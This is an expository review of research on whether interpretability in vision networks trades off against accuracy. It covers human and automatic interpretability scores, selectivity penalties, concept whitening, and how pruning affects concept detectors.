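Network Dissection depends on a fixed list of labels. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided labels by testing people directly. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two further images activates it more strongly. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%.

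The study compared nine networks, ranging from the old GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

With photographs as examples, all nine networks had interpretability scores of about 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, ranged from about 60% to 85% but showed no relation to the interpretability score. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved the score, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, a newer design, scored below GoogLeNet. When the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit, more accurate networks tended to score lower.

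A score of 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two images in each test were among the strongest and weakest activators in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. People could recognise what a unit responds to most but could not predict its behaviour in general.

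Some participants may also have chosen correctly without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images of middling activation, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 (compared with 83% in the original study) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (compared with 80%), probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. Measured from these baselines, the transformer does better than the ResNet. The original finding of "no difference" may therefore be partly due to the test being harder for some networks than for others.

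### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and that its developers had tuned to human judgements.

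Let E⁺ be the images that strongly activate a unit and E⁻ the images that activate it weakly. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two images to choose between, where q⁺ is the right answer. For either image q, s(q, E) is its average similarity to the images in E. The calculation is

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = σ( α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant the researchers fitted to a small sample of human results. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tests. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) = 0.30 and Δ(q⁻) = −0.10. With α set to 6 for illustration, p = σ(2.4) ≈ 0.92.

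A unit scores well if the images that activate it look alike and look different from the images that don't. A unit for "birthday party" might score badly because the images that activate it could look very different from one another, even though people have a name for what they share.

The automatic score correlates closely with the human results, at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole networks. Noise in the human data limits the best achievable correlation for individual units to about 0.82. To test the score's predictions on new units, Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 236 people to judge the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

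The researchers could then measure more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower average interpretability scores, a relation that had not appeared in the study of nine networks. The correlation was about −0.54, so accuracy accounts for a little under a third of the variation in average scores between networks. Much of the difference came from a subset of units that scored close to chance. The best units scored about equally well in all the networks.

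The frontier gives a better idea of how much accuracy a higher score would cost. These are five of the networks on it:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Machine Interpretability Score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

Going from GoogLeNet to EVA-02 raises accuracy by more than 16 points and lowers the score by only 0.018. Gaining the last 2.4 points of accuracy, from EVA-02 to CAFormer, lowers it by another 0.026. Even these drops may be avoidable, because none of the 835 networks was developed to raise this score.

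The score also fell as accuracy rose while a single network was being trained. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through its training images, the average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass, then declined as accuracy kept rising. They tentatively suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise from examples.

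The choice of score can reverse the ranking of networks. GoogLeNet came first among the 835 networks on the Machine Interpretability Score, but when Zhou and colleagues counted unique detectors, it ranked below VGG, DenseNet and ResNet, and above only AlexNet. The count is higher when the last convolutional layer covers many different concepts, whereas the Machine Interpretability Score is an average over units in nearly all layers, so units that match nothing lower it. Adding a hundred detectors for new concepts and a thousand units that match nothing would raise a network's count but could lower its average.

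### Repeats on newer networks

Comparisons of more recent networks give mixed results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses different automatic measures, based on the clarity and variety of the images that activate a unit. Vision transformers usually scored lower than other networks, in line with the human study. But smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower too, the opposite of what the Machine Interpretability Score would suggest. Network Dissection also works on newer designs, although *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that its labels vary a lot from one network to another.

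Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested people on the resulting features instead of on units. Two of the transformers were supervised. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve many tasks. Participants saw images that activate a feature, with the active regions marked. They either clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

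On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the larger supervised transformer scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. The foundation models also did worse than this transformer when people had to describe features. The comparison may favour the supervised networks, because the researchers used ImageNet both to train the autoencoders and to choose the features. People's confidence did not reliably match the scores, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking test.

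Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of their interpretability scores and performance on classification, on labelling the regions of an image, or on grouping the parts of an object. They therefore reject the possible trade-off suggested by the foundation models' higher accuracy on ImageNet. With only six networks, though, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, and the correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. The data are too few to show whether there is a trade-off or whether capability and interpretability are unrelated.

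Features that were active in one small region of an image were more interpretable, meaning easier to locate and describe, than features spread over much of it. The nine-network study found no reliable relation of this kind in single units, so the effect may depend on testing autoencoder features. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, is among the most capable of the six networks and scored well above DINOv2 on the clicking test. But the two networks differ in other ways too, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that only a direct experiment could show whether training for local features reduces performance.

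## What happens to accuracy when training rewards or punishes selective units?

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) showed that rewarding units in small image classifiers during training for responding to a single class lowers accuracy, while punishing them for it does little harm and sometimes improves accuracy. Other methods align units with labelled concepts while losing almost no accuracy, because they restrict the network much less.

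### Why change selectivity during training?

Trained networks differ in architecture, data and training, so a correlation between their interpretability scores and their accuracy has many possible causes. A more direct approach is to delete a unit by setting its activation to zero and measure how much accuracy falls. According to Leavitt and Morcos, such studies have produced conflicting results about whether class-selective units matter. Deletion can mislead because several units may detect the same feature. If three units detect fur, deleting one changes accuracy little, even if the network needs to detect fur. The other layers were also trained with the deleted unit present, so removing it can't show how accurate a network would be if it had never learned such units.

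Leavitt and Morcos therefore made selectivity part of the training objective. For each unit, they average the activation over all images of each class and compute

class selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the highest class average, μ_rest is the mean for the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit in the toy classifier has an average activation of 6 on dogs, 3 on aeroplanes and 1 on cars. Then μ_rest is 2, and the index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

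They average the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be class-selective. Training minimises

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. When α is zero, training is ordinary; a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α punishes it. At α = −1, for example, lowering the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 takes 0.13 off the loss, so the total loss still falls as long as cross-entropy rises by less than that.

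### Accuracy at different settings

In the main experiment, Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained 20 networks at each setting, from different random starting points.

| α | Mean class selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as at α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
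| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | above 0.35 | about 25% |

Ordinary training produced more selectivity than was best for accuracy. But as mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10, accuracy fell increasingly far below that of ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, even at α = 0.1.

Punishing selectivity brought no such gain in two other networks, which were trained to sort the small pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. In ResNet-20, cutting mean selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. In VGG-16, a fivefold cut lowered accuracy by 0.5% and a tenfold cut by about 1%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks.

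In ResNet-20, the reward also left many units permanently inactive, which could itself have reduced accuracy. To check, Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a type of unit that cannot become permanently inactive. No inactive units remained, but accuracy still collapsed when the reward was strong.

### Had the selectivity only moved?

A network could lower its selectivity penalty by rotating its activations. Each unit would then have a low selectivity index, but the next layer could still extract class-selective signals from combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos ran two checks for this.

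The first check used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how much two sets of activations differ, ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the punishment had only rotated the activations, a punished network would be as similar to an ordinary network as to another punished one. In ResNet-18, it was less similar to the ordinary network at every punishment strength except the weakest, and in ResNet-20 it was less similar at every strength. So the punishment did more than rotate the activations, although this check doesn't show whether the additional change was a loss of selectivity.

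The second check tested that directly by searching each layer for the rotation with the highest mean selectivity. This maximum fell as the punishment grew stronger, so selectivity had declined in all directions and not just in single units. But the maximum was always higher than the selectivity of the single units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed with the punishment. Some selectivity was still available to the output layer, which has to tell the classes apart.

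### Classes are not concepts

The class selectivity index does not measure how well a unit matches a concept. Suppose a unit detects sky perfectly, with an average activation of 4 on 100 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet and 0 on the rest. Its mean activation over all classes but the top one is 99 × 4 / 199 ≈ 1.99, so its index is (4 − 1.99) / (4 + 1.99) ≈ 0.34, which is about the average for an ordinary ResNet-18. A unit that responds to a meaningless mixture of cues found only in one class would score 1.

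Rewarding selectivity would make the sky unit a worse sky detector by pushing it to respond to a single class. Punishing selectivity would also make it worse, because the index is zero only if the unit's average activation is the same for every class. Leavitt and Morcos did not count concept detectors, so their results don't show how many remained in either case. The philosophical review *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) treats the detectors found by Bau and colleagues as examples of selectivity and cites these experiments as evidence that selectivity is unnecessary. The experiments support that claim for class selectivity, but not for concept detectors.

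### Larger networks and language models

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet dataset, punishing selectivity in all but the last group of layers. Accuracy hardly changed at α = −1, the best setting for ResNet-18, so the larger network did not show the two-point gain.

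The effect of a stronger punishment depended heavily on when it began. In ordinary training, selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and then fell, as the Machine Interpretability Score did in the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues followed. Punishing selectivity at α = −20 from the start lowered accuracy, and the network had not caught up after 60 epochs. When the punishment began one to five epochs later, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. Class-selective units therefore seem to help a network start learning, even if it can later do without them. Most of these comparisons covered only the first 20 epochs of a training run that normally lasts 90, so the final effect on accuracy could be different. Rewarding selectivity during the first epochs also lowered accuracy.

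In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos studied accuracy on altered images. According to Ranadive and colleagues' summary, punishing selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic changes in the images, while rewarding it made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to cause errors. The best level of selectivity therefore depends on which kind of accuracy matters.

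Researchers disagree about whether training should discourage units in language models that respond to a single concept. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) notes evidence that such units are rarer in larger models, and proposes suppressing them during training to improve performance. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) found no consistent relation between such units and model size in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They argue for encouraging these units instead, and added a penalty on correlated activations to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With Llama-2-7B, the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable rose from 44% to 56% on a toxicity test and from 11% to 22% on a sycophancy test. With the newer Llama-3-8B, the toxicity score rose by only one point.

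These gains are weak evidence that single-concept units help. Yan and colleagues did not directly measure how well units match concepts. Their main proxy is how dissimilar a layer's activations are for different inputs, which stays the same under any rotation of the units. They also suggest that the penalty works by reducing overfitting, which could improve the answers even if no unit matches a concept.

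### Concept whitening

Stronger evidence that alignment can be cheap comes from Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Their method replaces one batch normalisation layer with a layer that computes

z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

where z is the list of activations and μ is its mean. The matrix W whitens the activations, which means that it makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation Q, so the method is free to choose the rotation that best matches the concepts. It selects Q so that pictures of aeroplanes have high average activations on the first axis, pictures of beds on the second, and so on.

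Training alternates between updating the network's weights to improve classification and updating Q to improve the match with the concepts. Q changes after every 20 batches of images, while the weights stay fixed, and it stays fixed while the weights change. The concept objective therefore never changes the weights directly. Later layers could undo a pure rotation, but networks usually set negative activations to zero after the rotation, so the later layers need some retraining.

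Chen and colleagues took four networks already trained to recognise places, replaced one layer in each and trained them for one more epoch. They aligned three randomly chosen concepts at a time, using labelled pictures from another dataset, and averaged the accuracy over runs that replaced different layers.

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
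| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The small gains may come from the extra epoch of training. In ResNet-18, the drop in accuracy was somewhat larger than average at the 16th layer, where the axes matched their concepts best. Accuracy there was 53.5%, one point below the original. Going from three concepts to nine lowered accuracy by less than another half point, but nine is still a small fraction of the 512 axes in that layer. Chen and colleagues warn that removing all correlations may be too strict, since concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" naturally occur together.

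A network can ignore an axis that has been aligned with a concept. Chen and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the values on one axis among images and measuring how much the loss rose. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the network worse at recognising airfields, so it did use that axis. They also trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions and aligned two axes with the concepts "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 72.26%, compared with 71.65% for the ordinary network, but shuffling the age axis had almost no effect. Aligning a concept with an axis that the network ignores can be done without lowering accuracy much, but it explains little about the predictions.

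It can also be unclear what an aligned axis represents. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. It still ranked aeroplane pictures above others about 82% of the time, based only on these colours. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same weakness in directions found by probes. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) argues that separating concepts does not ensure that each has the right causal effect on the output. It therefore adds training losses for causal alignment and compares the result with the same network trained without them.

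Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) tested concept whitening outside image recognition in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*. Their network sorts 33,520 simulated crystals into three types by how the layers of atoms are stacked, and the concepts are three angles between atoms. Accuracy was 84.94% with concept whitening and 85.58% with batch normalisation. When they varied the weight of the concept objective, the whitened network's accuracy stayed between about 81% and 85%, with no sign that a higher weight lowered it.

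Joseph and colleagues conclude that whitening makes the network more robust, but their baseline was erratic, scoring about 82% when trained on 1% of the data and 79% when trained on half. Some of the differences may therefore be due to chance. The task also suits the method, since the angles differ between the stacking types. Aligning axes with concepts that are less relevant to the task might reduce accuracy more.

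### Filters for object parts

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) trained units to detect parts of animals, such as heads, without part labels. Their method assigns each unit to the animal that activates it most. An extra loss then rewards the unit for responding in one compact spot on pictures of that animal and not responding to any other pictures. The method therefore rewards a form of class selectivity as well as matching a part.

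Zhang and colleagues scored the result by adapting Network Dissection to animal parts and raising the required overlap from 0.04 to 0.2. A unit's score is the share of images in which its overlap with its best-matching part exceeds 0.2. In VGG-16 networks trained to recognise one animal at a time, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in networks that had to tell one animal from everything else, but rose by 0.5 to 8 points in networks that had to distinguish several animals. For example, VGG-16 went from 89.71% to 91.60% on six animals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving units clear roles early in training makes later learning easier, but they did not test this. They also added a convolutional layer to the interpretable networks, which may explain some of the gain.

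These results seem to conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who found that rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers still lowered accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues started from networks already trained on 1.2 million images, changed only the top convolutional layers, and used at most 30 classes.

### Why the costs differ

Rewarding class selectivity discourages units from sharing information between classes. The early layers of ResNet-18 have 64 units each, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If every unit in such a layer responded to only one class, at least 136 classes would activate no unit at all, and the later layers could not tell them apart. Eight units for shared yes-or-no concepts, such as fur, wheels and sky, allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which could in principle give every class its own pattern. Even a weak reward pushes the network away from this efficient use of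 its units. The problem is smaller in a top layer with hundreds of units and only six animals to distinguish, which may be why Zhang and colleagues could reward selectivity there without losing accuracy.

Concept whitening lets units share information. A picture of a person in bed can have high values on both the "person" and the "bed" axis, and most axes have no assigned concept. The rotation only changes how the layer represents its information, so any loss of accuracy must come from the whitening or from imperfect retraining. In terms of the constraint argument, the class selectivity reward can exclude the most accurate networks, whereas the rotation step mostly chooses among networks that are about equally accurate.

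*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) similarly found that, when only a few input features were present at a time, a change to the training of very small networks led to a different solution that performed equally well but had more single-concept units. Adding units to each layer increased their number further but required more computation. Simple attempts to reduce that computation by imposing sparsity on the network made performance much worse.

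## Does pruning an image network remove its concepts before it lowers its accuracy?

The one study that counted concept detectors in pruned image networks found that the number of detectors and the networks' accuracy both stayed steady until about 83% of the weights were gone, then declined together. Studies that used other scores had different results. One found that concepts became less distinct while accuracy stayed steady, and another found high scores in networks whose accuracy was no better than chance.

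### Three hypotheses and a count of detectors

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, set out three possibilities. Pruning might leave interpretability unchanged until the network loses accuracy. It might improve interpretability, if superfluous weights only obscure a simpler function. Or it might reduce interpretability, because a large network can represent many concepts in separate units, while a smaller one has to compress them.

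They tested these hypotheses on three ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network. (They write that they removed the weights with the highest magnitudes, but they evidently meant the lowest.) Removing individual weights leaves every unit in place, so a pruned network could still have as many detectors as the original.

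Frankle and Bau retrained the pruned networks with the "lottery ticket" procedure, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in the original training and trains them again from there. The name comes from the hypothesis that a large network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task on their own if they start from the right weights. Frankle and Bau chose this procedure because it gives a pruned network more freedom to learn new representations than a short round of fine-tuning.

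Frankle and Bau then ran Network Dissection on the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, with a stricter overlap cut-off than the original (0.05 instead of 0.04). After eight rounds of pruning had removed 83.2% of the weights, the networks were as accurate as before and had about as many detectors, for about as many concepts. With more pruning, both accuracy and the number of detectors declined. At 90%, accuracy was one percentage point lower, and after that it fell steeply. In their abstract, they write that the number of detectors holds until more than 90% of the weights are gone, but their results show a gradual decline starting after 83%. Detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than detectors for simpler concepts.

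Frankle and Bau conclude that weights unnecessary for accuracy are also unnecessary for this kind of interpretability, which supports the first hypothesis. The evidence is against the second, because removing most of the weights produced no extra detectors.

The number of detectors can stay stable even as many units gain, lose or change concepts. At a pruning level of 89%, nearly 80% of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept, so about 56% of the original detectors (0.8 × 0.7) kept their concept. Pruning may not have caused all of these changes, because the networks had also repeated most of their training. Frankle and Bau did not retrain an unpruned network from the same early weights, which would have shown how many units change concept without pruning.

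### High scores without accuracy

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet by removing individual weights, whole units, or the connections through which a layer receives its input. They then retrained the networks, usually for 50 epochs, and measured them with the Machine Interpretability Score, which is high when the images that activate a unit look alike.

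Light and moderate pruning did not lower accuracy. After 60% of the weights were removed by pruning input connections, the retrained network reached 72.3%, compared with 72.1% for an unpruned GoogLeNet trained for 50 extra epochs. With 80% removed, accuracy was 70.5%. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that this is still above the original GoogLeNet, but it is 1.6 points below the network with extra training, which is the fairer comparison. When they removed 89% of the individual weights, accuracy was 68% with pruning in several rounds and 66% with pruning all at once.

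The correlation between pruning level and interpretability score was 0.092, so pruning level accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the score. This also appears to support the first hypothesis, but a constant score is weak evidence that pruning has preserved anything useful. Some of the networks had not been retrained after pruning and still had high scores, even though their accuracy was about 0.1%, which is what guessing gives with 1,000 classes.

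Von Rad and Seuffert suggest that if a network's units mainly distinguish colours, each unit could be very predictable even though the network classifies images almost at random. This fits the two earlier cases in which simple features scored well: the randomised language models of Heap and colleagues, and the ResNet-50 whose score peaked in its first epoch.

Units in the last layer scored low in all the networks, although each stands for one class and should be easy to understand. In three pruned networks that von Rad and Seuffert checked, a unit's score was almost unrelated to how well the network recognised that unit's class, with every correlation below 0.09. The scores may be low because pictures of the same class can look quite different.

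### How CRAFT extracts concepts

Both of these studies scored single units. Pruning could also change the concepts that a layer represents through combinations of units, which is what CRAFT looks for. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, designed the method to find concepts without any concept labels. To explain the class "parachute", it works as follows:

1. Collect the images that the network classifies as parachutes, whether or not it is right, and cut them into small crops.
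2. Run the crops through the network and record the activations of one layer in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per unit.
3. Approximate this table as A ≈ U Wᵀ, where no entry of U or W is negative. Each column of W is a concept, written as a direction in activation space, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop.
4. Show people the crops with the largest amount of each concept, so that they can work out what it is.

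Suppose a layer has three units, and CRAFT finds a "canopy" concept with activations (4, 0, 1) and a "sky" concept with activations (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (2, 3, 1.5) is then half the canopy concept plus the whole sky concept. Since no amount can be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts.

CRAFT also measures how much each concept matters to the network's answer. It multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and passes them through the rest of the network. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

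Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th) ] / Var(Y)

where Y is the network's score for the class. The index is the share of the variation in Y that would remain, on average, if every multiplier but the i-th were fixed. If Y were 3 × canopy multiplier + 1 × sky multiplier, the two would contribute variation in the ratio 9 to 1, so canopy would have an importance of 0.9 and sky 0.1.

In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a network classifies a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two concepts that most influenced this prediction look like dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow.

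Fel and colleagues tested whether such concepts make sense to people. Participants saw five image crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and had to pick the odd one out. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests the concepts were coherent but far from obvious, even in an unpruned network.

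The method has other weaknesses. The same activations can have more than one factorisation, although Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs. They also acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name, which can lead people to see what they expect. The concepts may also leave out information that the network needs. *FACE* (2025) reports that a ResNet-34 running on activations rebuilt from CRAFT's concepts was only 40% accurate for the class "Train".

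### Concepts that blur while accuracy holds

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, applied CRAFT to a pruned ResNet-18. The network sorts photographs from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. They removed the smallest weights in several rounds, each time resetting the surviving weights to their original random values before retraining. At each pruning level they extracted ten concepts for the class "parachute" and described them:

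| Pruning level | Accuracy | Most important concept (importance) | Less important concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.15% | bright canopies against clear sky (0.495) | blocks of coloured fabric, sky with suspension lines |
| 10% | 83.08% | small parachutes in a clear sky (0.449) | red-and-white stripes, some mixed scenery |
| 20% | 84.31% | close-up canopies with sky (0.374) | blue sky, red canopies, some people and gear |
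| 30% | 85.58% | yellow canopies mixed with red-and-white patterns (0.358) | water and shoreline, unrelated green fabric, text |
| 50% | 84.99% | red canopy sections and multicoloured parachutes (0.320) | sky, vehicles, people, beaches |
| 70% | 83.99% | suspension lines, stripes and canopies (0.363) | coloured textures, text, structures |

Accuracy at 70% pruning was almost the same as in the unpruned network, but Suwal and colleagues judge that the concepts became less coherent from 30% onwards. If they are right, pruning can damage a network's concepts before it lowers accuracy, which supports the third hypothesis.

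The evidence is thin, though, because it covers one class and rests on the researchers' own visual judgement of the crops, with no independent raters and no score. Most of the blurring is in the less important concepts, while the top concept still shows parachutes at 70%. CRAFT also produced a new set of concepts for each network, and without repeated runs on several unpruned networks, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the pictures comes from pruning.

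Suwal and colleagues suggest that heavy pruning forces the network to compress different features into fewer activation patterns. But the network was most accurate at 30%, where the blurring began, so it can hardly have lacked capacity there. Resetting the weights seems at least as likely a cause, because each pruned network had to relearn its concepts from random values.

The odd-one-out task, with raters who do not know the pruning level, would be a better test than the visual judgement. The numerical measures in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) would also be better. They include how accurately the concepts rebuild the activations and how stable the concepts are when researchers extract them from different subsets of the data. These measures would show whether extraction had become less reliable in the pruned networks,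 but not whether a concept is meaningful to people.

### Different concepts for the same class

A pruned network may also keep its concepts but use different ones to reach its answers. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, pruned a ResNet-50 that identifies 200 bird species and an Inception-V3 that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. They removed 10% of the remaining weights in each round, then trained a concept bottleneck model on the activations of each pruned network. The bottleneck model predicts the class from named concepts alone, and the concepts it gives the largest weights for a class are that class's top concepts.

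For the house sparrow, the top three concepts in the unpruned network were a grey breast, black upperparts and brown as the main colour. At 77% pruning, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant lesions, the unpruned network's top concepts were all signs that doctors associate with malignancy. At 77% pruning, the second-ranked concept was a typical pigment network, which is clinically irrelevant to malignancy and had been the top concept for benign lesions. Other classes changed less. For example, the elegant tern's dagger-shaped bill and capped head were among its top three concepts at every pruning level shown.

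Some of these changes mean little. A bird with a grey breast usually has a grey belly and grey underparts too, so a small change in the activations can move the largest weight from one of these concepts to another. The top three concepts often changed after the first 10% of the weights were pruned. Ghosh and Batmanghelich did not train several concept models on the same network, so they could not separate the effect of pruning from that of refitting the concept model.

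In this study, with about 72% of the weights removed, the bird network's accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 48%, while the concept model's dropped from 75.7% to 66%. Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that the changed concepts may explain the network's loss of accuracy, but their results cannot show whether the concept changes caused that loss or resulted from it. The concept model uses the same activations as the network's last layer and seems to add only linear steps. Its 66% accuracy points to a different explanation, that the activations still contained much of the information the network did not use.

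Poor retraining may therefore explain much of the loss. Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50 was pruned more heavily and lost no accuracy. The bird dataset is also small, with fewer than 60 photographs per species, which would make it harder for a network to recover from pruning.

### What retraining does without pruning

Most of these studies lack an unpruned network that went through the same retraining, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) includes one. This study is separate from the work on object parts by Zhang and colleagues. Its main network is DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each class, Zhang took the 50 units in the last block that affect the class most and measured how well their activations separate images of that class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measures class selectivity, not how well units match concepts.

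| Version of DeiT-III | Accuracy | Separation of classes by units |
|---|---|---|
| original | 83.7% | 0.853 |
| retrained without pruning | 81.6% | 0.773 |
| 70% pruned, then retrained | 80.4% | 0.791 |
| 90% pruned, then retrained | 61.5% | 0.774 |

The network with 70% of its weights removed has a lower selectivity score than the original, but a slightly higher one than a network retrained without pruning. Retraining therefore accounts for the drop in selectivity, as well as 2.1 of the 3.3 points of lost accuracy. In a second transformer, DeiT-B, retraining also lowers the score, but pruning lowers it further. The effect of pruning on this score is small, and its direction differs between these two similar networks.

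Zhang also tested the second hypothesis, that pruning exposes a simpler function, by extracting a circuit for each of 100 classes. A circuit here is a small set of activations that can reproduce the network's decisions about a class when all other activations are replaced by their averages. The pruned networks' circuits had about a third as many weights at a pruning level of 70% and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Measured in activations, which are what a person would have to interpret, the circuits were slightly larger, at 15.8% of the network at both levels compared with 15.0% in the original.

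These circuits contain the weights a class depends on. Pruning 70% of the network's weights without retraining lowered accuracy on the American alligator class from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the pruned weights in that class's circuit, as extracted from the original network, brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, this repair reversed 93% of the drop in the probability assigned to the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

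The pruned transformers were also fragile. After Zhang replaced a random tenth of the activations with their averages, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the network at 70% pruning kept about half, and the network at 90% kept almost none. Fragility can make explanations look better than they are. A heatmap, which marks the pixels that matter most to a prediction, scores well if deleting those pixels quickly lowers the network's confidence. Pruning improved this score, but it also meant that deleting pixels in random order lowered the network's confidence. The heatmap's advantage over random deletion shrank from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 at 70% pruning and 0.01 at 90%.

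Suwal and colleagues also found that one of their two kinds of heatmap improved most on a similar deletion test at pruning levels of 50% to 70%, where the concepts looked most blurred. They did not report a comparison with random deletion, so the improvement could be partly due to fragility.

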